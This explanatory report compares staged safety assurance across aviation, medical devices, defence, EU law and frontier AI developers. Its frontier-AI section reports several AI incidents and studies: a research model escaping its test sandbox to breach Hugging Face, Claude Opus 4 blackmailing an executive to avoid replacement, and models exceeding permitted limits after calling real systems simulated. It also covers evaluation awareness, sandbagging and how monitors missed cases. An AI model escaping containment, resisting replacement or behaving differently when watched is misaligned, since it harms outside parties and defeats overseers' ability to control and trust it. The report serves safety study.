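**Learning process verification.** The company measures the chosen model's performance on the test set and tests the model against its requirements. It checks that small disturbances, such as sensor noise, don't change the output too much anywhere in the operating domain. It also tries adverse conditions such as snow and fog, inputs from outside the domain, and inputs designed to cause errors. EASA considers formal proof promising for this work, but in 2024 it found that the methods could evaluate only small regions around particular inputs.

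If the model falls short, the developers may have to correct the data or train again. EASA warns that this can invalidate the test set, in which case the company needs a new one. For a runway detector, that might mean another season of flights. A company that expects three rounds of training and testing should plan for three test sets.

During implementation and integration, engineers convert the trained model into software for the aircraft's computer. They have to show that the conversion has not made the model worse, then test the installed component and the system around it. They also review the data and learning steps to confirm that the evidence applies to the installed version. The results go into the final safety assessment.

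EASA does not accept models that continue to learn in service, and the 2024 process is designed mainly for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (2025) notes that engineers in other industries have also used the W-shaped process and that it has attracted criticism. Completing every step also doesn't guarantee that a model is good enough, because a company could set the acceptable levels too low at the start.

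### Which aviation documents are final?

The 2024 concept paper is guidance, not a regulation, but EASA can use it in an individual project by agreeing special conditions with a company seeking approval.

EASA took the first step towards general rules on 10 November 2025, when it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 and proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that correspond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, the public had three months to comment, and a second proposal was due in 2026 to apply the framework to individual areas of aviation. The specifications are still proposals, and EASA (2026) does not include the second proposal in the list of recent work it prepared for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation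 authorities.

EASA also published Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on 3 June 2026, with comments closing on 12 August 2026. EASA says the new issue adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge. It also adds advanced automation, where a human may supervise from a distance or be absent. This issue is also a proposal, and the 2024 version covers none of these systems.

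Industry is writing its own standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, which both develop aviation standards, has worked on the subject since 2019. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation based on the seventh draft, reports about 1,800 comments from the first SAE ballot and gives a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* still lists the document as a draft, with a later target of 31 December 2026. Companion documents with use cases and supporting information are due by mid-2027, so the first users may have no official examples.

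The draft has a W-shaped process much like EASA's. It still requires a functional hazard assessment, and engineers can't use the standard if the resulting level is stricter than C. The first issue covers only models trained in advance on labelled data. It leaves out information security and human factors, which the committee is studying separately.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA worries about the timetable, while the FAA thinks the draft focuses too much on how a company develops a model and too little on the model it installs. The FAA wants direct evidence about the deployed system, including its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input and the completeness of its data.

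The FAA has a good point, because two models from the same training process can behave differently in unfamiliar conditions. But to show by testing alone that a major failure happens less than once in 100,000 flight hours, a company would need about 300,000 hours without one, or 34 years of continuous flight. Even at level C, it will have to rely partly on evidence about the design and development process.

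For now, the FAA works case by case. One of its first cases is a small neural network from the equipment maker Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude. A conventional algorithm could do the same job but needs more computation. The pilots decide whether to follow the advice, and the function is at level D, the lowest level that needs assurance. Collins began with a document describing the network, its operating domain, the training data and the test results. The FAA and Collins then agreed on what evidence would show compliance and recorded it in an approved "issue paper". Both sides learned what to ask for by starting with a low-risk function, but they learned little about what a level C function would need.

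### Medical devices

In medicine, the division between early and final checks is clearest in the testing of user interfaces. IEC 62366-1, published in 2015 and amended in 2020, distinguishes formative from summative evaluation. Formative evaluations look for problems during design, and a summative evaluation at the end provides evidence that people can use the finished interface safely.

In a formative evaluation of software that marks suspected strokes on brain scans, five radiologists might try a mock-up. Some might assume that an unmarked scan is healthy when the software has failed to analyse it, and the designers would then add a warning. Five people are often enough to reveal such problems, because a problem that affects 30 per cent of users has an 83 per cent chance of appearing at least once. The evaluation doesn't need a working model, since the designers can fake its output.

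For the summative evaluation, the company needs to test the final interface under realistic conditions with people who represent the intended users. FDA's 2016 guidance on human factors recommends at least 15 participants from each group of users. If 15 radiologists complete a task without an error, the result supports only the claim that fewer than about 18 per cent of such users would make one. FDA wants the company to investigate each serious error, find its cause and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable, and it doesn't treat the test as a measurement of a failure rate.

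A summative evaluation shows whether doctors understand the software's output, but the company also has to test whether the output is right. In its draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, published in January 2025, the FDA recommends that companies describe how they collected and labelled their data, keep the test data separate from the development data, and report performance for relevant groups of patients with an estimate of the uncertainty. Where a doctor and the software work together, the company may need to test how well they perform as a pair. The draft also covers plans for monitoring the device after release.

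FDA guidance, even when final, only makes recommendations, and a draft is only a proposal for comment. Medical device law sets the binding duties. Since February 2026, the US quality rules have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485, which requires manufacturers to plan design validation in advance and carry it out on products representative of those they will sell. FDA reviews the evidence for most devices of moderate or high risk before they are sold. It doesn't set one accuracy threshold for all AI devices, which would make little sense because missing a stroke and missing a skin blemish have such different consequences. Companies can ask FDA for feedback on a test plan before paying for the study. FDA also has separate final guidance on changes that a company plans in advance.

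### Defence

The US defence framework by Kapusta and colleagues has three phases. In the first, a programme prepares for assurance by identifying what the system is for, what could go wrong and who has to be confident in it. In the second, it establishes assurance by gathering evidence for specific claims about the system. In the third, it has to maintain assurance while the system is in use, because missions, data and opponents change.

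For software that finds vehicles in drone video, preparation might include deciding whether an analyst will check every detection and how many missed vehicles are acceptable for the mission. To establish assurance, the team could measure how many vehicles the software misses in recordings from the intended region and test whether analysts notice its mistakes. If the unit moves from desert to forest, the original evidence no longer covers the mission, so maintaining assurance would mean testing again before anyone relies on the software.

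The framework suits military projects that field a system early and improve it in use, because it treats its last phase as equal to the other two. But it is a proposal written for the Department of Defense, and programmes need not follow it. It also leaves the people responsible for the system to decide how much risk is acceptable.

The department's directive on autonomous weapons is binding within the department. The 2023 version requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The first review can stop an unacceptable idea before the department has spent much on it, but the officials can't yet rely on test results from the finished weapon, so the directive also calls for rigorous verification, validation and realistic testing.

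The British Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) gives guidance on AI in safety-related aircraft systems. It is an informative notice and creates no new binding rules.

### Standards for several industries

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, covers AI and functional safety across industries. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop Class I technology under existing safety standards. For Class II, existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods to give the necessary confidence. For Class III, no such methods are known. The report also considers how a system uses AI, since a model that triggers an emergency stop needs more assurance than one that helps engineers write test cases.

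This classification is useful at the start of a project, when a company can still choose a simpler technology. But a technical report provides information, not requirements. ONR, the UK's nuclear regulator, has published a review of AI that covers both this report and ISO/PAS 8800, so interest in these documents extends beyond the industries that wrote them.

ISO and IEC are developing a more demanding successor, TS 22440, in several parts. According to ISO/IEC, the comment period for a committee draft of Part 3, which contains application examples, closed on 11 April 2026. A committee draft comes fairly early in the process, so its text can still change a great deal.

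*Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) is a published technical specification in ISO/IEC's 42119 series on testing AI systems. Under its approach, a team identifies a system's risks and chooses tests to match. The team can test the data and the model separately before testing the integrated system. For the stroke software, an early data test might check for mislabeled scans, a model test might measure missed strokes on scans from a new hospital, and a system test might check that the warning reaches a doctor in time.

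Part 3 covers formal methods, simulation and other forms of evaluation. The draft does not prescribe a single approach for all AI systems. National standards bodies voted on it between July and September 2025, and by the end of October it had gone back to the committee. ISO/IEC listed it as unpublished, so a company can take ideas from it but can't claim to comply with a finished standard.

### The EU AI Act

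The AI Act is law, but its testing duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as some that employers use to select staff, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

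Under the Act, providers must test a high-risk system at suitable points during development, and in any case before they put it on the market or into service. They must test it against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined beforehand and that suit the system's purpose. The Act lets providers set the thresholds, so they can choose lenient ones at the start, but defining them beforehand makes them harder to relax after a disappointing result.

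The Act's effect on a product depends on which part of its annex covers that product. Medical devices are in Section A, so the Act's requirements will apply directly, alongside the existing rules for devices. The manufacturer uses the conformity assessment those rules prescribe, and if they require an outside body, that body also checks the AI requirements. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where existing product law gives equal protection, which may reduce some of the Act's duties. Manufacturers therefore don't yet know exactly what they will have to show in August 2028.

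Cars and some aircraft products are in Section B, and the 2026 amendment moved machinery there. Most of the Act does not apply directly to these products. Lawmakers instead add its requirements to each sector's rules, which is why EASA is writing its own specifications.

The amendment also lets member states allow companies to test AI-enabled Section B products in real conditions before approval, under a plan agreed with the relevant authority. A company could use such a trial to find problems that don't appear on a test track. The company still has to protect people near the trial, so it needs good evidence from simulation and track tests before the trial begins.

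Systems on the market before the duties apply are largely exempt until their design changes significantly, except those intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030. This spares companies from reassessing every old product at once. It also gives them a reason to release a system before the deadline and then avoid significant design changes, even ones that would make it safer.

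### Methods, reasons and thresholds

| Sector | Early work | Needed before use | Who judges | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road vehicles | Hazard ratings and a search for triggering conditions | Vehicle tests and a safety case | An independent assessor; in Europe, also an approval authority | Voluntary published standards; PAS 8800 is provisional |
| Aviation | Functional hazard assessment, then requirements for the component and its data | Verified model and final safety assessment | EASA or the FAA | General safety rules in force; NPA 2025-07, Issue 03 and ED-324 not final |
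| Medicine (US) | Risk analysis and formative evaluation | Performance tests and, where needed, summative evaluation | FDA, for most devices of moderate or high risk | Device law in force; the 2025 AI guidance came out as a draft |
| US defence | Agreement on purpose, risks and claims | Evidence for the claims | Officials responsible for the system | The assurance framework is a proposal |
| EU high-risk AI | Tests during development | Tests against thresholds set beforehand | The provider or an outside body, depending on the system | In force, with duties from December 2027 or August 2028 |

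The early stage often determines how demanding the final one will be. An automotive team that wrongly rates a hazard as level A instead of D will use weaker methods and a less independent review, and may never produce the evidence that would reveal its mistake. Because analysts make these ratings when they know least about the system, they should recheck them after the first tests. For example, they may have assumed that drivers could easily override needless braking, but a simulator trial with ordinary drivers might show that most react too late.

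Standards are most specific about methods that engineers have used for decades. ISO 26262 grades techniques for testing code, and FDA recommends a minimum number of participants for a usability test. For trained models, standards more often call for a property, such as robustness, and leave the company to choose a method and justify it. This is sensible while methods are changing quickly, since a standard that had required neuron coverage would have committed companies to a poor measure. But it demands more of reviewers, who have to understand the method well enough to reject a bad justification.

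The largest gap is that none of these general documents sets acceptance thresholds for a model's errors comparable to the numerical targets for random hardware failures. No single figure would suit all systems, because the tolerable error rate depends on the harm and on what the rest of the system can catch. But without any figure, a company may choose whatever its model can already achieve. SMIRK's borrowed 93 per cent limit illustrates this risk.

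A better approach is to derive the threshold from the hazard analysis and agree on it with the regulator before training begins. Suppose the makers of the runway display decide that pilots can tolerate one wrong display in 10,000 approaches, but the regulator asks for one in 100,000 because pilots would catch fewer errors at night. To show the first figure with 95 per cent confidence, the company needs about 30,000 independent approaches without an error. The second requires about 300,000, so the company needs to know which figure applies before it plans the test flights. EASA recommends early, non-binding discussions between companies and authorities "to avoid late surprises in certification or oversight".

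## How do developers of general-purpose AI divide screening from full assessment?

Developers of general-purpose AI, the large models behind chatbots and coding agents, usually start by asking what a model can do, whereas a carmaker measures how often a detector fails. They might ask, for example, whether the model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon. If it plainly can't, they need few safeguards against that danger, but if it can, or might, they have to show that safeguards would keep the ability from causing harm.

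A full assessment can require specialists and laboratory studies, and a company trains many versions of a model. The main European code and the policies of two leading companies have therefore all combined a light check that developers repeat often with a full assessment that they do less often.

### Two levels in three documents

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers can comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Under its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), companies evaluate a model throughout its life. They run "lighter-touch" evaluations, which can be automated, at trigger points such as a set amount of training computation, a new stage of development or a wider group of users. They complete a full assessment before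 they put the model on the EU market, and then monitor it. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin sets out this sequence as a timeline. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission could begin to enforce the Act's duties on these providers on 2 August 2026.

Companies that sign the Code accept that they will often need state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced one can "conclusively" rule out systemic risk. Suppose, for example, that a developer gives a model 200 textbook questions on virology. A model that does no better than guessing probably couldn't help anyone make a dangerous virus, since the real task is much harder than the questions. But a high score doesn't show that the model could help, because laboratory work involves much that textbooks leave out. The quiz can rule out the risk only for weak models, so it becomes less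 useful as models improve. A low score is reassuring only if the developer tried hard to get the model's best performance and the model did not deliberately underperform.

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* set more precise triggers for a comprehensive assessment. In a preliminary assessment, Anthropic compared a model with the last one that had been comprehensively assessed. A new comprehensive assessment was due if automated tests in the risky areas showed a gain equivalent to at least a fourfold increase in "effective compute", or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had built up. Effective compute combines training computation with improvements in method. In the comprehensive assessment, staff worked out how the model might contribute to a catastrophe, tested for the abilities it would need to do so, and forecast whether further improvements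 would soon give it those abilities.

Anthropic compared each new model with the last fully assessed model rather than with its immediate predecessor. If each release were a threefold gain on the one before, comparing only with the predecessor could have let five releases add up to a 243-fold gain without a comprehensive assessment. Measured against the last fully assessed model, the second release would already be a ninefold gain and would trigger an assessment.

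Anthropic has since replaced this scheme. Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February, and version 3.4 (2026) took effect on 8 July. The new policy centres on Risk Reports, a Frontier Safety Roadmap and external review. In a Risk Report, Anthropic can weigh abilities and safeguards together, which it can't do with a test of whether a model has crossed a threshold. But GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that the reports and the roadmap still rely largely on the company's self-reporting.

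OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) pairs "scalable" evaluations, which are mostly automated, with periodic "deeper dives", such as attempts by experts to draw out a dangerous ability. OpenAI also uses the deeper dives to validate the scalable evaluations. If experts find an ability that the automated tests missed, OpenAI has reason to doubt those tests for other models too.

The framework has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI releases it, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, one way to reach Critical is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help.

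| Document | What triggers fuller assessment | What can end the inquiry early | What a change reopens |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | A planned release, or worrying results from light checks or monitoring | A simpler method that conclusively rules out systemic risk | The full assessment, if the change undermines the earlier reasons for accepting the risk |
| Anthropic's 2025 policy (replaced) | A fourfold gain, or six months of improvements | A gain below both limits | The comparison with the last fully assessed model |
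| OpenAI's 2025 framework | Automated results that suggest a threshold is near, or a request from its internal safety advisers | Results well below the threshold, if the advisers agree | The assessment, after an unexpected gain in ability or a major change in how people can use the model |

The trigger conditions in the two company policies depend mainly on a model's abilities. The update that made GPT-4o flatter its users would probably not have met them, since it changed the model's manner much more than its abilities.

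### Astra, from a preliminary warning to release

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, a research model at OpenAI escaped its isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI therefore lacked the monitoring that might have corrected its favourable early judgement of the model.

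OpenAI was more cautious with Astra, a stronger model then in development. On 7 August it concluded from preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what followed. OpenAI began to monitor all use of Astra with tools, which added about 20 per cent to the computation monitored, and required its strictest security for work on the model. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold while staff used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and test the safeguards.

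After more evaluations, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model met the Critical threshold, the first of the company's models to do so. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and has since released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

The precautions therefore began 25 days before OpenAI announced its firmer conclusion. This is a sensible way to use a screen, because OpenAI would have lost some time and computation if the warning had been false, whereas waiting for certainty would have let a model able to break into well-protected systems keep training under weaker controls.

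Whether OpenAI followed its own rule is less clear. The 2025 framework requires the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August many Astra jobs stopped, but some training and evaluation continued under the strictest controls. This complies if a model that "may be Critical" doesn't yet count as Critical, or if the new controls were already adequate. OpenAI judged both questions itself. In the same announcement, it said that the framework would change to cover training and release together. Two weeks later, it still used the old threshold to classify Astra.

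### Stage reviews and safety cases

On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out three stages: research, use by its own staff and release to the public. A Japanese account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), reports that a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI can stop training or withhold the release.

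During research, OpenAI does not yet rely on the model to behave as intended, so it trains frontier models without internet access and monitors everything they produce. Staff use is much riskier because the model can then reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. Before allowing staff use, OpenAI tests for particular failures, such as getting around security restrictions, and replays records of its employees' past coding sessions to see how the new model would act in them. Before public release, it adds more safety evaluations, automated attacks and, for the most capable models, tests by outsiders. It also reviews the alerts from the period of staff use. This review is much like the silent testing of a car, except that the model has been doing real work.

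OpenAI wants safety cases to support these decisions. In the simplest form, the top claim might be that continuing a training run is acceptably safe, supported by sub-claims that the model can't leave its environment, that monitors would notice if it did, and that staff could stop it before it did serious harm. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, calls such cases an "aspirational north star". It argues that developers should already have to produce structured safety documents to continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, but that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of ability.

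The third sub-claim shows why a reviewer should consider more than how fast a developer can carry out an order to stop. OpenAI can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of such an order. But 日本時事新聞 reports that when a model in training gained limited internet access on 20 September, monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began to look three minutes later, yet the job stopped only after about two and a half hours. Nearly all of the delay came before the order. In August, OpenAI had said that staff should pause a job if they couldn't dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes. If this was such an alert, they missed the limit by about two hours. OpenAI's monitoring now stops a job automatically when it detects that a model has reached the internet, which should help far more than carrying out the order faster would.

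### When a model recognises the test

A language model can sometimes detect that it is being tested and then behave differently, whereas a road sign is the same whether or not anyone is testing the car.

Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked models whether each came from a test or from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of Google's strongest models, reached an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people.

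A model's recognition that it is being tested matters only if it also behaves differently. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 control of a fictional company's email. The model learned that an executive planned to replace it and found a secret it could use for blackmail. The researchers told it to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of the runs in which it said it was being tested.

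With those two rates, a model that recognises the test half the time would blackmail in about 31 per cent of runs, and one that recognises it 95 per cent of the time would do so in about 9 per cent. A developer comparing these averages might conclude that the second model was much safer, although it would behave just as badly as the first whenever it thought the situation was real. However, the researchers sorted the runs by what the model said and did not assign its belief at random, so something else could have influenced both what it said and whether it blackmailed.

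In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examines four cases where its models entered real outside systems during security tests. The company built a simulated exercise that models could solve only by exceeding the permitted limits. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of attempts. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30 per cent, always after stating that the setting was simulated.

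The newer models were right that the system was simulated, so they might refuse to do the same thing on a real one. In that case, the 30 per cent figure would be too pessimistic. Or they might call a real system simulated when that suits the task, as Mythos 5 had done. Anthropic is cautious about how far the figures apply to real settings.

Another experiment comes closer to showing whether the model believed its targets were simulated or used that as an excuse. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the original incident and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model mention possible harm more often but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the preceding context were much more likely to interpret it as real. In July, Anthropic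 had reported that the models seemed to attack real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It now thinks that the models' reasoning was biased towards that conclusion, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what they said they believed.

Developers therefore can't rely on asking the model whether it noticed the test. Replaying real work sessions helps, because they contain fewer signs of a test. For models that hide their abilities, the fallback in the *Preparedness Framework* is to assume a cautious upper bound on what they could do if they tried.

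### Isolation is a claim too

In all four of Anthropic's incidents, the model's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but it did because someone had misconfigured the environment. The same outside partner had built all four tests. The models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking, which is normal in such tests but reasonable only if the environment is closed.

A team can verify the safety requirement that a test environment has no route to the internet. Before the test begins, a short program inside the environment can try to reach outside addresses, and a separate system can record all traffic at the boundary. The team should repeat the check while the model is running, since these runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours. A clean result covers only the routes the program tried, and a model that is good at hacking may find others. OpenAI therefore uses its own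 strongest models to attack the boundary, and has added layers so that one broken control is not enough to let a model out.

Because of the open connection, the tests also did not reliably measure either a model's skill in a closed exercise or its conduct in a setting it knew to be real. Each model was told the exercise was closed but saw evidence that it was not. Anthropic had never tested a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution, and its pre-release checks had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. An early hazard analysis might have found this case by applying the guide word "no" to the isolation and then to the solution, which gives an exercise with no isolation and no permitted solution.

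Anthropic began its investigation by searching about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a fourth because the search left out a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, examined 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no other incidents as serious.

Anthropic also ran its monitors on the old transcripts. The new monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour. But a monitor that reviews the model's written reasoning afterwards missed the worst case, because the reasoning led it to treat the setting as simulated. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) followed up on the incidents, and outside partners must now meet set requirements before running unreleased models without safeguards.

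### Compared with conventional safety engineering

Developers have good reasons to screen models before assessing them fully. OpenAI can improve and release models more often than before, so it wants tests that keep up. Fully studying every checkpoint, or saved copy of a model in training, would take up specialists' time on versions that nobody will release. Early checks are also a safety measure, because a capable model can do damage before it is finished. The models in the 2026 incidents did their harm during testing, which a stop-sign detector on a test bench could not do.

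Full assessments of general-purpose models have less information about the conditions of use to draw on than those of cars or aircraft. Hawkins's stop-sign detector has a table of 1,728 conditions, but a general-purpose model has no comparable table because people can ask it anything and connect it to tools that did not exist when the developer tested it. The developer can restrict some uses but can't list the remaining situations and sample from them.

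There is also no agreed failure rate. The 2025 framework counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties in the EU and California, uses a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. These figures define how severe an outcome must be to count. Aviation also has a limit on how often catastrophic failures may occur, about one in a billion flight hours, whereas OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, so a reviewer can't work out how many successful tests would be enough.

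Even if everyone agreed on a maximum failure rate, it would be hard to use because attackers deliberately search for a model's weaknesses, unlike a natural hazard such as fog that impairs a camera. If a filter fails on one dangerous request in 1,000 and an attacker can try 10,000 variations, the attacker should expect about ten successes, and more by learning from each failed attempt.

Companies could close the gap in independence sooner than the others. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Chief executive Sam Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive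 than he had promised.

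## When is an early check enough?

An early check is enough when it justifies the next step, which may be only to continue developing a model or to try it in a restricted setting. Suppose a stop-sign detector has no misses in 299 approaches, which supports a miss rate below one in 100. That is a good reason to continue development and might justify a small trial, but a carmaker would need much stronger evidence to release the detector.

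### What sets the bar

How much evidence a step needs depends on five things. Severity is how bad the harm could be, and exposure is how often the system gets a chance to cause it. Reversibility is whether anyone can undo the harm and how quickly the company can withdraw the system. Independent protection is anything that would catch an error without relying on the same model, such as a mechanical cut-out. Novelty matters because a team's estimates of the other four are least reliable when nobody has used that kind of system before.

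Regulators may prefer a simpler scheme. In August, FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper about medical devices that use generative AI. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the paper rates a device by how independently it acts and how consequential a wrong output would be. The Chamber, a business lobby, supports this approach and wants FDA to use it to help decide how much evidence to expect. On their own, though, the two ratings would be the same whether a device was used in one clinic or a thousand.

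**A low-risk example.** A carmaker wants a model to learn when each driver likes the heated seat on. Most errors would leave the seat too cold or too warm, and the driver could correct them with a button. The one serious hazard is that a driver with no feeling in their legs could be burned without noticing. A separate thermostat can cut the power above a safe temperature, whatever the model commands. The company then needs to check the thermostat in detail, but this is a conventional part that engineers know how to test. A few weeks of trials in staff cars would probably be enough for the model.

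**A high-risk example.** The carmaker also wants to try its stop-sign detector in ten cars, with the detector controlling the brakes and a trained driver ready to step in. Each car passes 40 stop signs a day for 20 days, so the trial covers 8,000 approaches. If the detector misses one sign in 100, it will miss about 80. If the drivers fail to react to one miss in 200, the cars will run an average of 0.4 stop signs per trial, which means about a one-in-three chance of running at least one. That risk seems too high for a public road.

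The team can improve the odds by starting with silent testing. The ten cars would record 2,995 approaches on varied routes in about eight days, at no extra risk to anyone. If the detector misses none, the supported miss rate drops to one in 1,000, and the chance of running a sign in the later trial drops to about 4 per cent.

The drivers' one in 200 is the least certain number here. A sign behind leaves is hard for both a person and a camera to see, and a driver who has watched the car brake correctly for two weeks may stop paying attention. The team could measure that number on a closed track by switching the detector off without warning.

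Release greatly increases the exposure. If 100,000 cars each pass ten stop signs a day, a miss rate of one in 1,000 means 1,000 missed signs a day, and the carmaker can't recall all the cars the same day. Unless an attentive driver remains in charge, the car needs a second layer of protection, such as a map of known signs.

| Next step | Heated seat | Stop-sign detector |
|---|---|---|
| Continue development | A colleague's review and a rough model | Hazard analysis and internal test results |
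| Restricted trial | Thermostat tests | Silent testing, track tests and measured driver reactions |
| Release | A trial in staff cars without a serious complaint | Independent tests of the fixed version, whole-car tests, a second layer of protection and a safety case |

The team should write down the criteria for each step before it sees the results. For a trial, the criteria should include its limits (which cars, which roads, what weather), the results that would end it, and the name of someone who can stop it without asking permission.

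### Proportionality in aviation

EASA wants assurance effort to match both the safety risk and how heavily people rely on the system. Its 2024 concept paper uses an assurance level, which reflects how critical the component is, and an AI level, which reflects how people and the system share the work. Together, these ratings determine which of the paper's objectives apply, which need independent checking, and which a company may skip. EASA treats the ratings as largely separate because a system that only assists a pilot can still be safety-critical.

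Novel technology needs even more scrutiny. EASA initially refuses to accept learned components above level C, partly because experience is limited and partly because some of the harder objectives lack accepted ways to meet them. It plans to revisit the limit as experience grows. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA describes its 2025 proposal similarly, with low-risk applications advancing faster. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that the proposal also allows "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas".

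The same principle applies to tools that aviation companies use in their own work. Qualifying a tool means showing it is dependable enough for its purpose. EASA says a tool may not need qualification if its outputs are "fully and independently verified". If people rely on an output in safety-related work without that verification, the company should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

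It matters that the verification is both full and independent. Suppose a model is used to find cracks in 10,000 photographs of engine blades, 20 of which show a crack. It flags 300 photographs, including 18 of those 20. If an inspector checks only the 300, she will catch every false alarm but miss the other two cracks, so the verification is not full. An inspector who checks all 10,000 with the model's marks already on them may trust an unmarked photograph too readily, so the verification is not fully independent.

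An inspector who examines every photograph unaided satisfies the principle, but the tool then saves little work. The exemption is most useful where an answer is much easier to check than to produce. For example, a model might plan a month of shifts for maintenance technicians, and a simple program could check the plan against every working-hours rule in a second.

### Do faults found late cost far more?

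The National Academies' main argument for starting early is that faults found late are much more expensive to fix, which is one of the most widely repeated claims in software engineering. Boehm and Basili (2001), in *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, wrote that finding and fixing a problem after delivery often costs 100 times as much as doing so during requirements and design. They added "often" to an older version of the claim because the ratio for small, noncritical systems was closer to five. They also noted that good architecture can lower the ratio even for large critical systems, by confining most fixes to small modules.

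NASA's estimates are even higher. In *Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle*, Stecklein, Dabney and colleagues (2004) set the cost of fixing a requirements error at 1 unit if engineers find it during the requirements phase. The cost rises to 3–8 units during design, 7–16 during manufacture, 21–78 during integration and testing, and 29 to more than 1,500 in operation. These figures are for projects like a large spacecraft or a military aircraft, where a late change may mean rebuilding hardware.

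Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, traced the claim to its sources and found that most writers relied on Boehm's data from the 1970s. They judged that only one of the nine "studies" Stecklein and colleagues cited in support, Boehm's own book, had real project data behind it. Several used fictitious examples. This criticism applies more to the supporting literature than to NASA's own estimates, which drew on five NASA projects.

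Menzies and colleagues then analysed records from 171 software projects completed between 2006 and 2014. They estimated the time per fault by dividing the time spent in each review or test phase by the number of faults engineers removed in that phase.

| Where the fault began | Median minutes in the earliest phase | In integration testing | In system testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before development | 10 | 15 | 11 |
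| Requirements | 13 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Coding | 10 | 14 | 13 |

None of the differences in the table was statistically significant. The only significant rise found was in the time to fix planning-phase faults, from 8 minutes in a requirements review to 24 in unit testing.

Late fixes may still take longer. Fix times varied widely, and some of the medians may come from as few as 30 faults, so the analysis could easily miss a doubling. It would be very unlikely to miss the 40-fold and 100-fold rises before delivery that the older charts show. Menzies and colleagues have good evidence against a universal increase of that size, but much weaker evidence that timing is unimportant.

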